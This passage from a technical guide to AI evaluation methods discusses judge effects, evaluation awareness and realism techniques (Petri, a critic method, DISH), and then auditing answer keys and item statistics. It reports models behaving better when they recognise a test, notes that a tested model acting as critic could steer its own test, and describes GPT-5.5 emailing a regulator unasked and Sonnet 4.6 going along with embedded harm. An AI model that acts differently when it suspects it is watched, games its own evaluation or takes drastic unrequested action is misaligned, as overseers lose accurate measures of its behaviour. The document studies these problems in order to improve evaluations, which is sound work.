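The model that plays the user also affects the score. For each of three quirks, Gupta and colleagues ran the same scenarios with four different models playing the user and Opus 4.1 as the judge. One quirk was becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. With GPT-5 as the user, the scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by about 1 point out of 10, compared with about 6 points with the other three, so anyone who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the quirk was barely there.

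Shifts like these would matter less if they moved every model's score together, because the ranking would survive. Gupta and colleagues checked this for *self-preferential bias*, a model's tendency to favour itself when it is supposed to be a neutral judge. They ranked four Claude models under different settings and measured the agreement between the rankings with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if every ranking is the same and 0 if they agree no more than they possibly could by cancelling each other out. The formula is

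W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of rankings and n the number of models. To find S, add up each model's ranks, take the difference between each total and the average total, and sum the squares. Here is an invented case with four models, ranked from most biased (1) to least biased (4) at four levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
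| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

The average total is 10, so S = 9 + 4 + 1 + 16 = 30, and W = (12 × 30) / (16 × 60) = 0.375.

When Gupta and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the models running Bloom, the agreement between the rankings was W = 0.38. Random rankings would agree at least that well about 21% of the time. Agreement was higher when they varied the number of examples in the seed (W = 0.66) or the length of the conversation (W = 0.63), which they take to mean that the rankings are mostly robust to those two settings.

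That reading looks generous. If one of four models comes last in every ranking, W is at least 0.6 however the other three are ordered, and it averages about 0.7 if their order is random. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, which is enough to produce values like 0.66 and 0.63. The results support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, but they are weak evidence for the order of the other three.

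Bloom had earlier ranked these four models in the same order as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 system card. Its seed for that comparison contained four examples modelled on the system card's test, so the rankings may not match in settings very different from those examples.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises that a scenario is artificial may behave better than it would with a real user, and the test would then overstate its safety.

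Models recognising that they are being tested may have affected Bloom's own results. Across its four tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly indicated that they suspected a test. The three Claude models also had rates near 0 for delusional sycophancy. They may be well behaved or they may have noticed the test, and we cannot tell which from the score. Grok 4's rates on the four tests ranged from 43% to 70%, so recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour.

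An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives more direct evidence. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common in the automated audit, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The result is from the model's system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

#### Measuring recognition

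The simplest measure is to count how often the tested model mentions a test in its reasoning or replies. This misses cases where the model detects a test but doesn't mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models to see how much the count misses. In each model, they found a direction that separated test questions from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. (AUROC is the chance that a random test question scores as more test-like than a random real message, so guessing gives 0.5.) Yet at least 93.9% of replies did not mention a test. The internal signal also predicted very poorly which questions would lead the model to mention one, with correlations below 0.19.

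The internal signal is imperfect, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, it would be unwise to treat a model's silence as evidence that it has noticed nothing.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by showing a judge two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. This measure does not depend on unprompted remarks by the tested model.

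How often a judge can tell a test transcript from a real one depends heavily on the real transcripts in the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. If the real transcripts are all routine programming, a judge can do well by picking the more dramatic transcript as the test, without noticing anything artificial about it.

#### Making scenarios more realistic

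*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and studied whether they could distinguish testing from real use. Later work adopts its distinction between two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Some clues come from the environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results, and better simulation can remove them. Others come from the task itself. For example, a model has good reason to be suspicious if it learns that it will soon be shut down and happens to have the means to prevent it, but that clue can't be removed because the test depends on the same situation.

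Petri 2.0 tried to make the environment more realistic by adding more detailed scenario instructions and a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. They also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so unobtrusive that the tested models missed them. If a model doesn't notice an unguarded password, for example, the test can't show whether it would have left the password alone.

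Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In tests of whether a model cheats on an impossible programming task, this raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a shutdown scenario, the same materials left the rate near 0. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

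*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the tested model as a critic. Before each auditor message is sent, a separate copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses the more convincing version. The main experiments ran four of these revision chains in parallel, with two revisions in each.

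| Tested model | Realism win rate, standard Petri | Realism win rate, with critic | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Every rate is still well below 50%. The method also gives the tested model some influence over its own test, which it could exploit to pass. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they found that the revisions moved scenarios away from their intended subject. This happened mostly when GPT-5.5 was the critic, because its advice seldom took that subject into account.

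Their other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside the real software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tools are genuine. A version is available as an add-on for Petri 3.0. In programming scenarios, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 9% to 21%, but the gains for most other models were too small to distinguish from chance. Combining DISH with the critic gave the highest rate for each of the five models tested.

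Scenarios can also start from real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two methods that do this. LURE replays a real session and adds a test request at the end. A method from OpenAI has a new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed, and it produced rates of evaluation awareness close to those in ordinary use.

#### What realism does to the score

Greater realism does not always reveal more misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the programming tasks. GPT-5.5's score fell in the experiment with the critic, and Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the fall to the scenarios. In standard Petri, much of the model's concerning behaviour was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The model acted this way after it had seen clear evidence of wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to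 stand down and had nobody to turn to. The more realistic scenarios never combined all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead.

Sonnet 4.6's score moved in the opposite direction. In the standard scenarios the harm was explicit, and the model refused. When the harm was part of routine work, the model often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. In both cases the critic changed what happened in the scenario as well as how real it looked, so the change in score does not measure the effect of evaluation awareness alone.

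Researchers can also leave the scenarios as they are and discard the conversations in which the model recognised the test. Gupta and colleagues tried this on 150 conversations testing Sonnet 4.5 for self-preferential bias. When they removed those that the judge scored 7 or more for evaluation awareness, lack of realism or failure to test the behaviour, the elicitation rate rose slightly.

Suppose the model recognises the test in 30 of the 150 conversations, and shows the behaviour in 6 of those 30 and in 48 of the other 120. The overall rate is 54/150, or 36%. Excluding the conversations in which the model recognised the test, the rate is 48/120, or 40%.

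The filtered figure of 40% is not necessarily more accurate. The discarded conversations may have had the most extreme scenarios, in which case filtering changed what was tested as well as removing stated suspicion. The filter also keeps every conversation in which the model noticed the test but did not mention it. Comparisons between models need particular care, because each model recognises different scenarios and filtering therefore leaves each with a different test. Dropping a scenario for all models if any of them recognises it would keep the comparison fair, but the remaining set would be smaller and probably milder.

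## Finding faulty questions and answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses a point. Models can also score on questions they couldn't otherwise answer if the options give the answer away. The drug-trial item, in which a drug cut the rate of heart attacks from 8% to 6%, could have either of these faults or several others.

| Fault | How it could occur in the drug-trial item |
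|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key says that doctors must treat 25 patients to prevent one heart attack, when the answer is 50 |
| Ambiguous wording | The question is "By how much did the drug cut the risk?" |
| Two correct options | One option says that 6% of treated patients had a heart attack, and another says that 94% did not |
| Hint in the options | Three options are bare numbers and the fourth is "50, since the rates differ by two percentage points" |
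| Missing information | The passage says only that the drug cut the rate by a quarter |
| Faulty grading | The grader accepts "50" and rejects "50 patients" |

If a drug cuts a risk from 8% to 6%, the question "By how much did the drug cut the risk?" has two correct answers, 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 25%. Both are standard ways to describe a treatment effect, so if the key lists only one, a model that gives the other will be wrongly marked down. Asking "By how many percentage points did the drug cut the risk?" would remove the ambiguity, but a writer who has one reading in mind may never notice the other.

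When a model adds options meant to be wrong to an existing question, the question becomes more likely to have two correct answers. *BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit, separate from the generator BenchMaker, that checks multiple-choice questions against 19 writing rules. In one test, it checked MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-question benchmark MMLU with extra options written by a language model. The rate at which it detected correct options marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. Models score lower on MMLU-Pro, perhaps partly because of these faults.

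Sometimes the question and answer key are fine but the grading is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a human inspection of the first 100 GSM8K questions, as scored by the evaluation framework HELM. Of the roughly 30 invalid questions, about 28 had grading problems, one had a wrong key, and one was ambiguous.

A question with several correct written answers needs a key that lists them all. If a question asks for a prime number below 10 and the key lists 2, 3 and 5, a model that answers 7 loses the point. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) covers a school-testing system with 43,227 scored items from ten generators. In open-format items, its judge diagnosed 316 key errors as missing answers and 33 as answers that the key should not have accepted.

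### Format rules and computed answers

Format rules are the easiest check to run, and the weakest. A short program can confirm that every item has a question, that the key matches one of the options, and that no item appears twice. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, found published tests with keys pointing to options that did not exist, empty answer fields, and text made unreadable by encoding errors. A program can also count how often the longest option is correct, since length can hint at the answer. But format rules cannot show whether a key is right, and a key of 25 in the drug-trial item would pass all of them.

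When a question asks for a calculation, running code can determine the correct answer. For algebra, *symbolic comparison* checks whether two expressions are equivalent, so a grader can accept x² + 2x + 1 when the key is (x + 1)². These checks are good at catching arithmetic errors and some grading faults.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits MedCalc, a benchmark that asks models to calculate clinical scores for patients. The audit flagged items under 40 of the 55 scoring questions. The recurring faults, which correct arithmetic would not have fixed, were taking the wrong facts from the patient's record, combining them with the wrong logic, and asking for a score that the record could not support. The audit recommends keeping the unanswerable questions and changing their keys to "N/A", so that a model gets credit for declining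 to answer.

### Having several models solve the items

When a program can't check the answer to a question, a team can have several models answer it without seeing the key. If the key to the drug-trial item is 25 and five models independently answer 50, someone should check the key.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied this check to 73 multiple-choice questions from three human-written statistics exams. If at most one model answered a question correctly, a reviewer compared its answer key with the original exam. The reviewer found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam that supplied 25 of the questions. The other flagged questions were difficult, relied on an image or referred to another part of the exam.

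When models disagree with the answer key, the item is worth checking, but the key isn't necessarily wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examines benchmarks whose key marks which of two replies is better. It reports a manual check of 27 items on which every general-purpose model on its panel disagreed with the key. Some keys were plainly wrong, such as one that marked a reply with no Java code as better than a complete Java program. In other items, the choice was a matter of taste. Statistics on how models answer each item can also identify suspect items where the disagreement is less extreme.

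The method misses faults that do not make models fail. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that used model answers to select items for more intensive review. It acknowledges that defects go undetected in items that all the models answer correctly. An item with a hint in its options is likely to be missed this way. An ambiguous item is also missed if every model chooses the reading in the key, as is an item with a wrong key if every model gives the same wrong answer.

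Models can also pass a faulty item from memory. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One task had hidden tests that required a parameter the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

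#### Why failed items contain more wrong keys

A team that wants a harder test may keep only the items that a strong model fails. This concentrates the wrong keys. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items (3%) have wrong keys and that the model solves 90% of the sound ones. It fails 97 of the 970 sound items. It also appears to fail all 30 items with wrong keys, assuming that it never makes the same mistake as the key. The share of wrong keys among the items kept is:

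30 / (30 + 97) ≈ 24%

The problem gets worse as models improve. A model that solves 97% of the sound items fails only 29 of them, so about half of the items left in the test have wrong keys. Because wrong keys are concentrated among the failed items, those items are a good place to look for faults. With the 90% model, a reviewer could find all 30 wrong keys by checking the 127 items it fails instead of all 1,000.

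### Rating items with a judge

A judge can look for faults that would not stop a model from answering correctly. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) includes a rubric for a judge to score mathematics questions from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including whether the labelled answer is correct, whether only one answer is defensible, whether the wrong options reflect real misconceptions and whether anything gives the answer away. The study's material includes about 1,000 human-written questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, as a baseline for about 2,100 generated ones. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a given score is good.

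The evidence on how well model judges find faults is mixed. *Fantastic Bugs* reports that when OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of those it flagged really were invalid. That figure doesn't count any invalid questions that o1 missed. The test also favoured the judge, because o1 saw several model responses next to the answer key, and in most of the faulty cases the grading software had rejected a correct answer.

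When the judge in the school-testing system saw the same items again, it repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts on open-format items, compared with 96–99% of its "pass" verdicts. A single "fail" verdict from this judge is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The counts of 316 missing answers and 33 wrongly accepted ones rely on the same judge, so their exact ratio is also uncertain.

#### What average ratings hide

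*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini model to generate 2,703 questions about microscope images, then had four models rate a sample of 200 on five qualities, each from 1 to 5.

| Rating model | Average over the five qualities | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.86 | 4.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.71 | 4.81 |

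Xiao and colleagues consider this strong evidence of near-expert quality. They report an overall average of 4.08, although the four averages in their table come to about 4.3. Either figure is a poor measure of how many keys are wrong, because answer correctness could average 4 even if a quarter of the questions had wrong keys and scored 1, as long as the rest scored 5. The four models rated the same questions, so the differences between their averages come from the raters. A list of the questions that each model marked as wrong, with an expert's verdict on each, would be much more informative.

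Xiong and colleagues gave their two judges a more useful scale for BenchHarness. For answer validity, a score of 1 means that the key has been verified as wrong or the question can't be solved. A 2 usually means that two options are equally correct or that a missing detail changes the answer. But the judges and the human reviewers still often disagreed. The judges' scores for answer validity averaged 100 out of 100 on four of the 16 tests, but the reviewers found 12 faulty items in those four. Three of the four tests include audio, and the judges worked from transcripts, which may explain some of the misses.

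On another test, about small details in photographs, the judges' average score was 90.1 and the reviewers found eight faulty items. If the judges had given those eight the lowest possible score and every other item full marks, the average would have been about 97, so they must also have marked down many items that the reviewers accepted.

How the ratings are combined also matters. AlQadi and colleagues had two models apply ten yes-or-no criteria to existing Arabic benchmarks. Native speakers reviewed any item that either model scored below 7 out of 10, or whose two scores differed sharply. The process removed 436 of 14,163 items from ArabicMMLU, a set of school exam questions, but only one of 13,986 from a set based on a Saudi aptitude test. Because each criterion counts for one point, an item whose only fault is a wrong answer key might lose just a point or two and pass without review. It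 would be safer to reject any item that fails the criterion for a correct answer, whatever its total score.

### Expert review

Experts can recognise ambiguous terms and correct mistakes that several models share. They are usually the strongest check and the most expensive, so many projects use models to reduce the number of items experts review.

*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to generate questions about sports and health coaching. A model rejected the items it rated as moderate or high risk, and experts approved, revised or rejected each of the rest. All 15 models tested then answered all 113 single-answer questions correctly, apart from any requests that failed for technical reasons. Wrong answer keys are therefore unlikely among these questions, but the questions are also useless for comparing these models.

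*PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used quality scores, answers from several models and expert review to select 1,200 petroleum engineering questions. The best model on each format answered 65.3% of the multiple-choice questions and 74.3% of the true-or-false questions correctly. Because even the best models missed so many questions, how carefully the experts checked the answer keys matters more.

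Experts make mistakes too. Li and colleagues had three experts grade answers on 300 rubric criteria, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The individual experts matched the final grades on 81–86% of the criteria, compared with 62–76% for three judge models. This comparison favours the experts, because their own grades helped determine the final ones. The study also tested grading answers rather than checking items, though both require people to interpret a rubric.

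The BenchHarness reviewers checked all 3,200 items and found 59 faulty ones, but GPT-6.1-Sol, which had built the items, also assisted with the review and could have repeated its own misreadings. Reviewers can reduce this risk by judging each item before they use the model's analysis, as engineers did in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A team that can't afford to do this for every item could do it for a random sample.

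#### How much a clean sample proves

In Xiong and colleagues' study, two reviewers also labelled the same sample of 50 items from each 200-item test. They judged whether each item made real use of the supplied material and whether it required the intended skill. An item failed a check if either reviewer objected. In 13 of the 16 samples, no item failed the check for the intended skill.

A clean sample of 50 still leaves room for a fair number of faulty items. Suppose that 10 of the 200 items are faulty and the reviewers choose 50 at random. The chance that the first faulty item falls outside the sample is 150/200. If it does, the chance for the second is 149/199, and so on. The chance that all ten fall outside is:

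(150/200) × (149/199) × … × (141/191) ≈ 5.2%

With 11 faulty items, the chance of a clean sample falls to 3.8%. At the 95% confidence level, a clean sample rules out 11 or more faulty items but not 10, which would be 5% of the test. A clean sample of 100 would rule out five or more. These limits also assume that the reviewers recognise every fault they see.

Three of the 800 items sampled across all the BenchHarness tests failed to require the intended skill, so the overall rate of such items is probably low. The limit of 10 matters to someone using a single test.

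### Faults in tests written by people

Recent audits have found high fault rates in prominent human-written benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified had already been through a quality check, in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 programming tasks and 500 were kept. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

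The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that rejected correct solutions because they did not match an unstated detail. One test imported a function by a name that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. In one task, the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the description covered only one while the tests covered all three.

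The audit looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The 445 unflagged tasks did not get the deeper review, so the true share could be higher.

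Broken tasks do not always lower a model's score. The best models pass 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so if 30% are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

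These rates are much higher than the 1.8% of BenchHarness items that reviewers found faulty, but the audits counted different things, so the gap does not show that models write better tests than people. For example, a SWE-bench task can be broken because its hidden tests are too strict, which cannot happen with a multiple-choice question. The FrontierMath figure covers all the errors that the update addressed, and a few of them may have left the answer unchanged.

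The amount of checking also differed. OpenAI's agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, and five engineers then examined each flagged task. A less thorough review would have found fewer faults and made the benchmark look better. The items differed too, since there are many more ways to make a mistake in a research-level mathematics problem than in a question about a photograph.

A fair comparison would use random samples of human-written and model-written items on the same subject and of similar difficulty. The same experts would check both samples against the same criteria, without knowing which items a model had written.

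## Testing whether a generated set measures what it claims to

A team could generate 200 questions like the drug-trial item, have experts confirm every answer key, and still have a poor test of whether models can interpret medical trials. If every question asks for the number needed to treat, the set mostly tests one calculation. A model could get full marks but fail to notice that a trial stopped early or enrolled only healthy young men.

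*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the standard names for two ways a test can fail to measure what it claims to. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test leaves out part of the skill, as in this example. *Construct irrelevance* means something other than the skill affects the score. If each passage were 30 pages long, for instance, the score would depend partly on how well a model finds two numbers in a long document. A reviewer who checks one item at a time can easily miss both problems, because each item looks fine. Finding them takes statistics on the whole set or a comparison with outside evidence.

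### Difficulty and discrimination

The *difficulty* of an item is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, so a low value means a hard item:

p = test-takers who answer correctly / all test-takers

*Discrimination* is how well success on one item tracks success on the rest of the test. The usual measure is the *point-biserial correlation*, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one variable can only be 0 or 1:

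discrimination = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average score on the rest of the test among models that got the item right, M₀ is the average among those that got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of these scores across all the models. The scores exclude the item because it would otherwise partly correlate with itself.

Suppose that five models take a test with these results:

| Model | Score on the rest of the test | First item | Second item |
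|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Right | Wrong |
| B | 0.8 | Right | Wrong |
| C | 0.6 | Right | Wrong |
| D | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |
| E | 0.2 | Wrong | Right |

For the first item, M₁ is 0.767, M₀ is 0.35, s is 0.245 and p is 0.6:

((0.767 − 0.35) / 0.245) × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ +0.83

The second item has the opposite pattern and a discrimination of −0.83. Its answer key is probably wrong, since the two weakest models gave the keyed answer and the three strongest didn't.

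However, five models are too few to be confident about any single item. If three of the five solve an item by luck, there is a one in ten chance that they are the top three, which gives a discrimination of +0.83. If two solve it by luck, there is a one in ten chance that they are the bottom two, which gives −0.83. An item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, has no discrimination because there are no two groups to compare.

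High discrimination also doesn't make an item valid, because the formula compares the item only with the rest of the test. If most of the questions reward finding numbers in long documents, the items that reward it most will tend to have the highest discrimination. A good question about trial design might then have low discrimination. In the worst case, a generator makes the same error about the topic in most of the keys, and the few items with correct keys have negative discrimination.

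### Finding bad questions from response patterns

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* turns these statistics into a method for choosing which questions experts should review. It starts from the common practice of summarising a model's ability with its average score. That practice makes sense only if the test measures a single ability. In that case, the chance that a model with ability θ solves an item follows the *Rasch model*, where z is a number for how hard the item is:

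chance of solving the item = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

If all the items in a set measure a single ability, a more able model has a better chance on every item, so no two items should be negatively correlated across models. If an item correlates negatively with the others, either the item is faulty or the assumption of a single ability is wrong.

The researchers tried this on nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the questions by their average correlation with the other questions, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real faults.

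That figure should be compared with the base rate of faults in GSM8K. Roughly 30 of the first 100 questions are invalid, so even a random sample would contain many faults. Still, the method found faults that earlier reviewers had missed. They had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and an expert who followed the statistics found 16 more.

One of the faulty items, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, is supposed to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. It asks in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better than models that understood the request. A reader who knows the slang could easily approve this item, but the fault is visible in the pattern of answers.

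A few bad questions can change a ranking a lot when the models' scores are close. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second place on GSM8K after an earlier team revised the benchmark.

The method needs many models that differ from each other. Two models from the same developer often make the same mistakes, so the second adds little information. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is far more than most teams run on a new test.

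A sound question can also produce a negative correlation if it measures a different skill. Models that are good at one skill are usually good at others, which keeps the correlations positive, but a negative one can still appear if being better at one skill makes a model worse at another. For example, a more capable model might be more likely to refuse a borderline request. The benchmarks consisted mostly of exam questions, so the 84% may not apply to tests that a model wrote.

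### How well different models write tests

Zheng and colleagues applied these statistics to model-written tests in BenchBench, where each generator works from the same topic cards and quotas. Six generators, plus two more for English computer science, wrote 16,669 items. A panel of ten test-takers (12 for English computer science) answered them. Automatic checks and a model reviewer removed 10.7%, leaving 14,893. The test-takers gave about 152,000 answers to the remaining items, and a judge graded the 22% that no program could grade.

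The results for the six main generators, all of them models in use in 2025, were:

| Generator | Items removed | Average discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 0.826 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 0.812 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 0.857 |
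| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 0.808 |

The items were fairly easy for every generator, with more than 80% of answers correct on average. That leaves limited room to separate the better models.

Generators that had more items removed also had lower average discrimination among the items that passed the checks, with a correlation of −0.62. This suggests that when a generator's items often fail, the ones that pass are weaker too. Zheng and colleagues think many of the items that look hard are really ambiguous or have unstable keys.

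The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because it is based on only six data points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.95 to +0.38. The correlation also depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest removals and the highest discrimination. Without that model, it is about −0.15. For English computer science, where the results include eight generators, the correlation is about +0.04. It is about −0.56 for Chinese computer science and −0.54 for one of the medical sets, so the pattern may be real in some subjects.

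Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between models' skill at writing tests and their skill at answering them. They measured writing skill by combining a generator's discrimination, its share of removed items and its share of items with negative discrimination. They conclude that writing tests is a partly separate ability. But at most eight models both wrote and answered questions, and a rank correlation across eight models has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The data are therefore consistent with both no relationship and a strong one. A team choosing a generator should probably try several models on its own subject instead of assuming that the model with the best scores will write the best test.

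The generators' ranking also varied by subject. Qwen3-Next had the lowest discrimination overall but the highest in Chinese computer science, at 0.434. Llama 4 Maverick ranked second of eight in English computer science and last of six in Chinese computer science, where the checks removed 23.9% of its items.

With ten test-takers, chance alone typically moves the discrimination of a single BenchBench item by about 0.3 in either direction, which is as large as the averages in the table. Averaging over hundreds of items reduces this uncertainty, but all of them rely on the same small panel.

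Two people also checked a sample of the items and gave complete ratings for 146. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five items (3.4%). They gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the items, mainly because nearly all the items were fine. They agreed on only one of the five flagged items. The sample is too small to confirm that the generators with the most removals wrote the most faulty items.

### When human-written and model-written items disagree

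*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) tested whether models get similar scores on the human-written and model-written items in Anthropic's 2022 question set, as they should if both kinds of item measure the same tendencies.

Human-written and model-written items meant to measure the same trait often gave different results. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written items and 88% of the model-written ones, so the two sets would lead to opposite conclusions about whether it tends to seek power. Across all 16 categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. The gaps were statistically significant in 14 categories.

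Power-seeking was one of the categories with reversed answer keys, which could explain much of the 63-point gap. If only one of the two sets had a reversed key when the researchers calculated the scores, correcting it would change 25% to 75%, or 88% to 12%, and either way the gap would shrink to 13 points. A reversed key can't explain all the gaps, though, because they appear in so many categories.

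The topics and format of the questions also differed. The human-written items all ended with a cue to answer, and some had up to eight options. The model-written items had two options and inconsistent headings, and a few had hints such as "(CORRECT)" next to an option. A simple classifier using embeddings of the items could tell the human-written ones from the model-written ones 99% of the time.

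The researchers then had a newer model write fresh items on topics they had extracted from the human-written ones, such as the appeal of power and ideas for running the United States. The gap in scores fell to 2–3 percentage points. So a model can write items that give nearly the same result as human-written ones if it covers the same topics. But this only shows that the two sets match. If the human-written items concentrate on presidents and neglect control of computer systems, the generated items will too. The researchers left the topic instructions out of their final datasets for this reason.

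#### Why neither set is a gold standard

The audit gives some reason not to assume that the human-written items are sound and that the gap is the model's error. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated items from 1 to 10. The model-written items averaged 8.1, the human-written ones 7.2, and the examples that Anthropic's researchers had written for the generator 7.5.

The rubric limits items that directly ask about a preference to a score of 7, while items that describe a realistic situation and ask what the model would do can score 8 or more. The average rating could therefore be higher simply because the generator wrote more situations. There are good reasons to prefer situations, but a higher score doesn't show that an item predicts behaviour any better. The judge also scores items one at a time, so its scores can't show whether a category as a whole neglects an important topic.

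When two sets that claim to measure the same tendency disagree this much, at least one must measure it poorly, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, researchers need models whose tendencies they know independently of either set. One way to get such models is through prompting, as in the Bloom experiment, which used models prompted to have quirks. Here, a team could instruct one model to seek power and another to avoid it, then give both models both sets.

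#### The limit test

The audit's *limit test* is similar but uses a single model. GPT-4o mini first answers the questions normally. It then gets the definition of power-seeking and answers twice more, choosing the most power-seeking replies and then the least. If the items are clear and the answer keys are right, it should score near 100% when choosing the most power-seeking replies and near 0% when choosing the least.

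Suppose a set of 100 items scores 85% on the first of these runs and 20% on the second. The model failed to choose the power-seeking answer on 15 items when it was supposed to, and chose it on 20 items when it was supposed to avoid it. Those items need checking. The researchers found that items that failed the test were often mislabeled, confusing to them too, or about something so unethical that the model refused to answer. A reversed answer key would be obvious, because the first score would be low and the second high.

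Some categories had a narrow range for a different reason. In the self-awareness questions, many of the wrong answers required the model to talk as if it were human, for example by saying that it loves spicy food. Models tended not to give these answers even when told to, so the questions could hardly produce a low score.

A narrow range doesn't always mean the items are bad. The model may refuse, or it may not understand the concept well enough to apply it. On some datasets, better instructions extended the limits by up to 35 percentage points even though the questions stayed the same. The test also makes little sense for questions that measure ability, since telling a model to be as good as possible at mathematics doesn't give it the answer.

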